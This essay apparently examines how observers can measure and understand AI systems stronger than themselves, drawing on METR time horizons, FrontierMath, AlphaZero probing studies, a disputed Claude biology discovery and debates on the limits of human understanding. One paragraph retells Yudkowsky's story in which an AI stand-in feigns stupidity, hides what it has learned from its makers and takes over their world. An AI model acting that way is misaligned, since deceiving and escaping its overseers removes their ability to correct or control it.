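Dunning later studied the problem with Jeremy Cone, calling it the "Cassandra quandary" after the prophet whom nobody believed. They found that people are better at picking out the worst performers among their peers than the best. This would happen if people marked others' answers by comparing them with their own. A student who got 12 of the 20 grammar questions right would give a perfect paper 12 out of 20 and a copy of her own paper 20 out of 20. Mahran cites research which found that AI systems used as judges also give higher scores to systems whose mistakes resemble their own.

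Critics have argued that much of Kruger and Dunning's main result is a statistical artefact. If every student ignored their own performance and guessed the 66th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose average is about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 20. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though no student had less insight than any other. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a version of this argument in 2002, attributing the pattern to people's tendency to rate themselves above average and to the unreliability of a single test.

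Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their scores on a reasoning test, without sorting people into quarters. They found no sign that low scorers' estimates were especially inaccurate, and concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artefact. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic tests online with thousands of people and found more support for the effect. Their data best fitted a model in which low scorers were also less able to tell whether each of their answers was right.

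The dispute is about how people rate themselves. The artefact can't explain why the weaker students were worse at marking *other* people's tests, which is the relevant finding for an observer of a stronger agent. Only 36 students marked tests, five each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Measuring AI systems in human working time

AI evaluators now face a similar problem, since the systems they test outperform the people they can hire for comparison on some tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability with a "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR times skilled people doing a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for how the model's success rate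 falls as the human time rises.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

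A horizon of 27 hours is an average, not a limit on what a model can do. The model will complete some tasks that take people much longer and fail at some that take them an hour. Because the average covers only tasks of a certain type, it is weak evidence of how the model will do on other work, as one would expect if intelligence doesn't fit on a single scale.

The measurement becomes less precise as models improve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved so much of the task set that few failures remained to indicate the limit of its ability. A model that completes nearly every task might have a horizon slightly longer than the longest tasks or many times longer, so the lower limit is much better established than the upper one.

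The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) said in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. For some tasks, no human attempt succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such problems. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

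Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor also doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take half an hour, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily with time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

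Tasks without checkable answers need a human judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Low scores on such tasks may show a real weakness, but they are harder to interpret than a program's failure to run, because a judge can overlook a good idea.

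*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the projections greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, where the work is messier. The comparison is good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as a forecast of performance at work, but weaker evidence about ability, since a model may fail at work because it lacks information that a benchmark task would have included.

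### A test that models outgrew

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. Most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer could be checked automatically. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives the history. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

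The two scores come from different versions of the test. OpenAI had found more errors in the problems than expected, so Epoch AI used two AI models to flag suspect problems and asked mathematicians to check them. It corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Some of the earlier failures may have been caused by errors in the problems, but this can't explain most of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored only about 35% on the new version.

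The early successes were doubtful as well. AI systems had solved three of the problems by July 2025, but their solutions relied on correct assumptions that the systems had not justified. The mathematician Jay Pantone wrote the last problem to be solved. He said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own, a difference that the answer alone would not have revealed.

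Once the best model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer distinguish it from a better one. Epoch AI has added problems whose answers nobody knew. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so the examiners can recognise a solution they could not have found themselves. Astra solved two of the 68, but each attempt had a fixed budget, so this result doesn't show that it can't solve the others.

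### What trends add

An observer can use a trend across many systems to estimate roughly how far one system's ability is likely to extend beyond what it has shown, which can't be done by testing that system alone. If the best horizon is 27 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months, a new model 3.6 months later should have a horizon of about 54 hours, and one of 500 hours would be surprising. The trend gives only a probable upper limit, and it depends on the new system having been developed in much the same way as the old ones.

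Comparing systems also cancels some errors. If every human time in METR's data were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the time it takes a horizon to double would stay the same. This is why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, although individual horizons changed a great deal. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel. For example, METR may have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

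The estimated trend also depends on which systems and tasks are included. METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months, a doubling time nearly twice as long as the latest estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Those fields are easier to train for because their answers are easy to check automatically, so other abilities may not have accelerated similarly.

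Forecasts from a trend can be very uncertain, as Cotra's show. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Within weeks METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and in March she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. If horizons had then doubled every 3.6 months, they would have reached about 75 hours by late November. Kinniment and colleagues published a figure of 27 hours, which is inside her original range, but they used a harder set of tasks, so we can't tell from it whether her January forecast or her March correction was closer.

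A long series of failures by earlier systems is an even weaker guide to what the next one can do. Every model before July 2025 had failed nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, and 14 months later one solved nearly all of them. An observer who meets a single agent of unknown origin doesn't even have earlier versions to compare it with, so the agent's ability may lie anywhere above what it has already done.

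## Working out how a stronger agent learned, and whether its concepts can be understood

An observer can know everything an agent does and still not know how it learned to do it, as with Stockfish's training history. Suppose four pupils hand in identical answer sheets, with all 100 multiplication questions from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9 correct. For 7 × 8, the first pupil recalls the answer from a memorised table. The second tries one number after another, dealing that many counters into eight piles until every pile holds exactly seven. The third gives the answer her older brother always gives, and the fourth works out 7 × 10 and subtracts 7 × 2.

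Other evidence could tell the pupils apart:

| Pupil's method | Typical mistake for 7 × 8 | Reply to 12 × 13 | Progress while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 54, from another part of the table | No answer | One answer at a time |
| Search | 55 or 57, from a miscount | 156, very slowly | Mostly right from the start, gradually faster |
| Imitation | Whatever her brother gets wrong | Only if she has heard his answer | Follows her brother's |
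| Reasoning | 63, after subtracting 7 only once | 156, from 120 + 36 | Many answers at once |

Looking at the pupils' scrap paper would probably be the fastest way to settle the matter. For an AI system, the equivalents are its errors, how quickly it learns a new kind of task, copies of it saved during training, and its internal workings.

This evidence can mislead, because the first pupil would also get 12 × 13 right if her table went up to 20 × 20. The observer has to know where the table ends. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the blogger eukaryote makes a similar point about an AI model that Samuel King and colleagues used to generate new viruses that infect bacteria. The post compares it to a language model given extra training on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*. If a user types the poem's first line and the model continues with a sailor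 and an albatross, it is only recalling the poem. A reader who knew neither the poem nor the training data might think the model had composed it.

### What AlphaZero learned and when

An agent may also use a skill differently from how it learned it. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. During training, a search used the network to explore promising lines of play, and the network learned to match the moves the search preferred. After training, the network could choose moves without any search.

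DeepMind kept copies of the network from throughout its million training steps. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used these copies to find out when familiar chess ideas appeared. Their main tool was a probe, a simple formula that tries to calculate a human concept from the network's internal numbers. For king safety, they took positions from human games, recorded Stockfish 8's king-safety score for each one, and looked for a weighted sum of a few internal numbers that came close to it. They then tested the formula on new positions. Its accuracy is

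r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average),

so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one about 0. If a probe works better on a later copy than on an earlier one, the network must have changed, because the positions and the method are the same.

Probes for Stockfish 8's overall evaluation did very badly at first, began to improve after 16,000 training steps, and scored above 0.75 in the deeper layers from 64,000 steps onwards. McGrath and colleagues also looked at which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who was winning. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) was the first to become predictive, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess textbooks.

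Standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. When White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares (1.e4), Black has 20 possible replies. The untrained network gave each about the same probability, so the four standard replies had a combined probability of 20%. Their combined probability rose to 80% during this period.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, found a similar order from games alone. Before seeing the other results, he studied 100 games from each of several matches between earlier and later copies. He concluded that the copy from step 16,000 had only a crude idea of material and lost through bad exchanges. The copy from step 32,000 understood material well but underestimated the attacks of the copy from step 64,000. So an expert could work out part of the order without looking inside the network. But he needed games from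 several stages of training, which someone watching only the finished program would not have.

### AlphaZero and the history of chess

Human beginners also learn the value of the pieces first, but the history of human openings looks very different from AlphaZero's training. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of move i. Always playing the same move gives 0 bits, and an even spread over all 20 possible moves gives 4.32.

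| | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 0.33 bits (1400–1800) | 1.87 bits (end of the 20th century) |
| AlphaZero, three training runs | 4.32 bits (untrained) | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits (a million steps) |

In the earliest recorded games, people nearly always opened with 1.e4 and gradually adopted other moves, whereas AlphaZero started by playing every opening move and narrowed its choices during training. Some of this contrast arises because an untrained network plays at random, while the earliest recorded players already knew the game. The sample of human games also includes only 135 from before 1800, and AlphaZero's final figures reflect some randomness that its developers added during training, so the opposite directions of change are more informative than the exact numbers.

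Some of what AlphaZero learned depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four training runs came to prefer the Berlin Defence, with probabilities of 93% and 89%, and the other two preferred a pawn move, with 89% and 86%. According to McGrath and colleagues, these replies differ little in theory. Human players long thought the Berlin slightly worse, and it became fashionable only after Kramnik championed it, but AlphaZero could come to prefer it soon after learning the basics.

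McGrath and colleagues probed a second training run and found that the concepts developed in much the same way. Someone who knew the training method might therefore predict that a new network would learn about material early, but not which defence it would choose.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, because the probe may have detected something else that usually accompanies it. Changing one concept and leaving everything else alone would help check this, but this is often impossible in chess. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

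The probes give some evidence about how the network chooses its moves. They could often detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network apparently looks at least one move ahead before the search begins. An observer who knew only that AlphaZero had a network and a search might have guessed that the network just recognised patterns and that only the search looked ahead.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

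These probes can only look for ideas that people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and test for one by checking whether another agent can learn it and use it in a task.

Their method starts from the search, which prefers one line of play and rejects others. Let z⁺ be the network's internal numbers at some point in the preferred line, and z⁻ the numbers at the same point in a rejected one. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, for which

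v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every point they compared. The expression v · z means multiplying each internal number by its weight and adding the results. Since this sum is never lower in the preferred line, v may represent something that AlphaZero is trying to achieve there. For a plan that avoids something, they reversed the inequality.

They then kept only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. A concept also had to be teachable to another AI system, which practised on positions that illustrated it and then had to do better on similar ones.

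Schut and colleagues tested the basic method on ideas that chess players already know. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers in the direction of v for a known idea, the network solved more of the puzzles that required that idea. This is stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because it shows that the numbers affect the choice of move.

Four grandmasters (Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line of play, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

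| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each phase | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one by only a single puzzle. The final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. But the scoring may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments but chose another. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, says that the results "suggest" an improvement, whereas the first version said that they "show" one.

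One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. A grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on it before the teaching and two out of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, to tempt Black into chasing it with a pawn, and planned to retreat it to the same good square afterwards. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then get the better position by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would have lost without Black's pawn move.

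Another grandmaster apparently failed to learn a concept about using extra space when behind in material. In the first phase, the player found AlphaZero's move but missed a queen move that was part of the plan. In the last phase, the player rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could try to keep the extra material by moving a rook. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there. So the correct answer in the first phase didn't show that the grandmaster understood the whole idea.

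Both AlphaZero studies relied on access to the network as well as its games. Schut and colleagues argue that people who study only the games interpret them using ideas they already have, and so may miss new ones. We can't infer from their experiment how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that another AI system couldn't learn.

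### A disputed discovery in virus DNA

Outsiders usually lack this kind of access, so they may be unable to tell how an AI system reached a result. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI model Claude had found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The company said Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

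Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search, in which about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One system combined a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody knows what the new system does or has shown that it can edit genes.

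Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had found the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story from September, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) gives more of Mestre's account. His team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not yet published. It had used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and he was concerned that this material had been used to train later models.

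CNN covered the dispute in October in Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). According to Recul, Mestre told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." He did not claim that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had depended on more human direction and existing knowledge than Anthropic's description implied.

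Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. In its technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that the session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while reading the DNA, and attribute this to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

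Claude might have noticed the repeats without help, picked up a hint from its training data, or followed a lead from Anthropic's scientists. The enzyme, the partner gene and the repeats would look the same in each case. A match between the Copenhagen team's description and Claude's wouldn't show which happened either, because both could have come from reading the same kind of DNA. The transcripts and internal signals are better evidence, and they support the view that Claude could spot the pattern itself. But they don't rule out a hint, because a model that had picked up a hint about where to look could still notice the repeats there.

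The disagreement over how much humans directed the work is partly about which stage to count. Bot Mutiny reports that the search ran "without human intervention", according to the technical report. It also reports that in the later analysis the authors gave directions while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out to CNN that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

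Outsiders could learn more by examining Claude's training data and comparing it with dated drafts from Copenhagen. They could also repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre's team had shared anything. If that model also found the system, it would show that Claude could have made the discovery without the team's work, though not that it did.

### Proofs that people can and can't follow

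How a mathematical proof was found matters less to people who want to understand the result, because the proof contains the reasons for believing it. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in quantum computing. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

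The conjecture is about low-degree polynomials that take in a string of bits and give a number between 0 and 1. It says that at least one bit has a substantial effect on the result, unless the result is nearly the same for every string. If a quantum computer reads its input only a few times, such a polynomial gives its probability of answering yes. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, work out the polynomial that remains, and repeat. For most inputs, it would never need exponentially more reads than the quantum computer.

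The proof checker Lean has certified the model's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so mathematicians could have trusted the result without following the argument. But Scott Aaronson, who made the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The proof doesn't necessarily show how the model came upon its ideas, but people still learned from it why the conjecture is true.

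Other correct proofs are much less helpful. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour, such as 3, 4 and 5, satisfy a² + b² = c². They also showed that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a person reading 2,000 characters a minute without a break would need about 190,000 years to read it. A program can check it, but the case-by-case calculation gives people no simple reason why the limit is 7,825.

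### The case for permanent limits

People can't read the 200-terabyte proof because it is too long, but there may be other things they couldn't understand however much time they had. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. He pointed out that a monkey may be able to understand things a rat can't, and a person may be able to understand things a monkey can't. He thought people might be cognitively closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

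In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert wonders whether there are things people can't even ask about. People can at least ask how brains produce consciousness, while a single-celled paramecium can't ask any questions. Wolpert observes that human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. This may be because such strings are well suited to describing the world, or because human minds can't produce any other kind of description.

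Nobody can give an example of something humans can't think of, so Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants have somehow made humans work for them. In one of his stories, the humans can only give the ants information. They tell the ants where to find food and where the predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus strikes.

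In another story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them there. The ants don't understand what is happening, and the humans couldn't explain it to them even afterwards. Conitzer worries that people may be equally unable to give sensible instructions to a superintelligence. If he is right, people might not understand what a superintelligence was doing even if they watched it closely and it explained itself honestly.

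The comparison leaves out the fact that people, unlike ants, can describe what they don't understand and ask about it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar objection to McGinn's use of animals. A monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer. The animal examples therefore don't show that people can understand some questions whose answers they could never grasp. They are more relevant to Wolpert's worry about questions people can't even ask.

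### The case that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being could explain. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. A general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, if it has enough time and memory. People could therefore carry out any computation that a superintelligence can, just as a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. If they were too slow or forgot too much, they could build tools to help. On this view, a superintelligence may be far ahead of people but can't have explanations that they could never understand.

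The computational part of the argument isn't enough by itself. The chip in a washing machine could also run any program if it had enough memory, and some people argue that the same is true of an ant's brain, but neither understands infectious disease. What a mind can understand depends on how it learns as well as on what its hardware could compute. Deutsch accepts that general-purpose hardware isn't enough. He says people can also create new explanations, an ability he thinks a mind either has in full or lacks.

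This all-or-nothing view is hard to reconcile with how much people differ. Some people learn quantum physics easily, and others never manage it. If some of the second group would still fail with eternal youth and a good computer, then either people divide sharply into two kinds or the ability to understand comes in degrees. If it comes in degrees, some minds could have more of it than any human. A supporter of Deutsch can reply that people differ in their interests, knowledge and available time, and that anyone could learn the subject eventually. That claim can't be tested, because nobody has unlimited time.

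Conitzer thinks it's plausible that language, culture and help from AI will let people understand much more than they do now. But he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that people will be able to understand everything important. He suggests quantum physics as possible evidence of a limit, since physicists have had a century to develop a good intuitive understanding of it and haven't made much progress.

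Quantum physics is weak evidence for a limit on human understanding. Physicists can calculate with the theory and test its predictions very precisely, but they disagree about how to interpret it. Several of the interpretations make the same predictions, so the disagreement may come from the available evidence and not from the human mind.

Conitzer and Deutsch also mean different things by what people can do. Conitzer allows people better tools and more knowledge but assumes that their brains stay roughly as they are. Deutsch also allows additions to the brain itself. If people could grasp an idea only after enlarging their memories, Deutsch would count it as within human reach, but Conitzer would not.

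### Running, checking and understanding

The argument from computation shows at most that people could carry out every step of a superintelligence's reasoning. In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks only English following a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. The replies make sense to Chinese speakers, but the person has no idea what they mean. Some critics answered that the person and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the person couldn't explain any of the replies. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's calculations by hand might likewise be unable to explain its conclusions.

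People can sometimes check a result that they could neither have produced nor explained. Ants that noticed fewer deaths after humans treated their colony for a fungus would have evidence that the treatment worked, even if they didn't know what a fungus was. But observers can only check what they can perceive. If humans farmed anteaters, ants that saw them killing the anteaters but never saw them raising them would think the humans were helping.

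Understanding requires more than either. Someone who understands an idea can use it in new cases and say what would happen if the circumstances changed. Schut and colleagues tested the first ability by giving the grandmasters new puzzles. Memorising AlphaZero's earlier moves would not have helped a player solve these. Two correct answers out of four suggest that a player had learned part of the concept, so understanding seems to be a matter of degree, at least by this test.

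None of these cases shows whether human understanding has a permanent limit. Experts understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, but that shows only that people can understand some things an AI system discovered first. The grandmaster who failed to learn AlphaZero's idea about space had seen only four examples of it and had limited time to study them. Schut and colleagues thought the concept might be inherently difficult, or the player might have needed more examples.

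## How a superintelligence would acquire knowledge

People disagree about how much a superintelligence would need to observe to understand the world. Much of the argument goes back to Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as able as Einstein are one in a thousand. One day stars all over the galaxy start to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Astronomers write the changes down as bits. The bits fall into groups of 32, and each group closely resembles the one before it. After 512 groups the pattern starts approximately repeating itself, so people arrange the groups in rows of 512. The stars stop after a month and a half, when there are 256 rows:

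32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

Two theories survive the ten years before the next grid arrives. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that only fit data everyone has already seen, people show bright students just the first 32 rows of the first grid and test the students' theories on the other 224. The first 128 bits of the second grid fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third grid shows how the movements speed up or slow down, which forces a major revision, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

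The people on Earth stand for an AI, and the aliens sending the message stand for its human makers. Half a billion years on Earth take three days for the senders, so the frames arrive about five milliseconds apart by the senders' clock. When the senders try to teach the word for "rock", the people on Earth realise that the senders have badly underestimated them. They pretend to be stupid, talk their way into the senders' internet and take over the senders' world. The senders suspect nothing. They see only replies that the people on Earth wrote to look harmless, and they cannot see how much the people on Earth have worked out from the frames.

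Some readers objected that the people in the story don't start from nothing. They have thousands of years of science and a great deal of mathematics from their own universe, and only need to adapt what they know. A mind that had seen only the frames would find the task much harder. This objection is fair if the story is taken as a model of a mind with no background knowledge, but an AI system trained on human writing has a lot of background knowledge.

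### What one bit can do

Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can learn. He says one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

Suppose a learner has eight equally likely hypotheses, and each predicts whether the next bit will be 0 or 1. If four predict 0 and four predict 1, either result eliminates half of them. If seven predict 0 and one predicts 1, a 1 would eliminate seven at once, but it has only a 1 in 8 chance of turning up. The share that the learner should expect to eliminate is

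(1/8 × 7/8) + (7/8 × 1/8) = 14/64 ≈ 22%.

In general, if hypotheses with a total probability of q predict a 1, the expected share is 2q(1 − q), never more than a half. A single bit can do better by chance, but a learner can't rely on that.

Three ideal bits are therefore enough to pick out one of eight hypotheses, and 30 to pick out one of a billion. A learner who eliminated only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each bit would need about 72 bits for the billion. If a physical theory takes 10,000 bits to write down, then 10,000 ideal bits could pick it out from all the others of that length. A single grid in the story contains about 400 times that many bits.

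Yudkowsky gives two reasons why real data are far from ideal. The first is that a repetitive message can't convey more than a compressed version of it. If a learner is already 99% sure of the next bit, for example, seeing it provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average. The second is that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity unrelated to it.

Yudkowsky argues that the limit on how fast anyone could learn is very high. A supernova's power is also limited, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it. An ideal learner using Solomonoff induction would extract far more from the grids than the people in the story do. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at very long odds, that even a superintelligence would come nowhere near using its data efficiently. The limit therefore doesn't show how close a superintelligence would get to it.

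### Three frames of a falling apple

The story's most disputed claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. Yudkowsky writes that the theory might rank below Newton's mechanics but would be "under direct consideration". He adds that the superintelligence might guess it from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

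Showing acceleration takes at least three frames. If the camera takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts to fall at the first, it falls 5.4 mm by the second frame and another 16.4 mm by the third, so it is speeding up by about 11 mm per frame. A learner that knew nothing about the camera could measure this only in pixels.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He agrees that the first few images would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre would move further than those near its edge, some would vanish on one side and new ones would appear on the other. From this the learner could guess that it was seeing a solid object in three dimensions.

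After that, he argues, the frames quickly become less useful because they are so alike, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More detail doesn't help if it is the wrong detail, just as an expensive camera records no more than a cheap one when both have their lens caps on.

Many theories would also fit the footage. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might speed up without any outside cause. Newton's explanation requires an object that is out of view and about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture. Even if the learner guessed that masses attract each other, it would still have to find out how the attraction changes with distance. Over a fall of one metre, an apple's acceleration would increase by about one part in three million under Newton's inverse-square law and one part in two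 million under an inverse-cube law, but a webcam can't measure either increase.

The blade of grass poses a similar problem. Its shape suggests a downward force, but the learner can't see its weight or stiffness, and a blade twice as heavy and twice as stiff would bend in the same way.

### Why gravity needs an instrument

Two falling apples should attract each other if Newton is right. titotal calculates how strongly for apples of 0.1 kg that are half a metre apart. By Newton's law the force is

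F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

and each apple's acceleration is

a = F/m ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s².

titotal gives 2 × 10⁻¹² for both figures, so his acceleration is more than ten times too small. Two of his other numbers are wrong as a result. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not five days. In ten seconds each would move about 13 times the width of a hydrogen atom, not once.

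His conclusion still holds after the corrections. If each pixel covers a millimetre, an apple would move about a millionth of a pixel in ten seconds. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the apples. Averaging over many videos wouldn't solve this, because the apples might change the flow of air in a way that pushed them together, and the learner couldn't separate that push from gravity.

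A webcam could detect the gravitational attraction between apples in empty space, where each apple would move a millimetre in about two and a half hours. But somebody would have to put the apples there and keep everything else away from them. Henry Cavendish did something similar on Earth in the 1790s. He used lead balls of about 160 kg, which attract 1,600 times as strongly as an apple at the same distance, and hung smaller balls from a wire that twisted under a very slight force. He enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. Nobody would produce such an arrangement by accident, so a learner that only watched could wait a very long time for the equivalent.

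### Proposing a theory and confirming it

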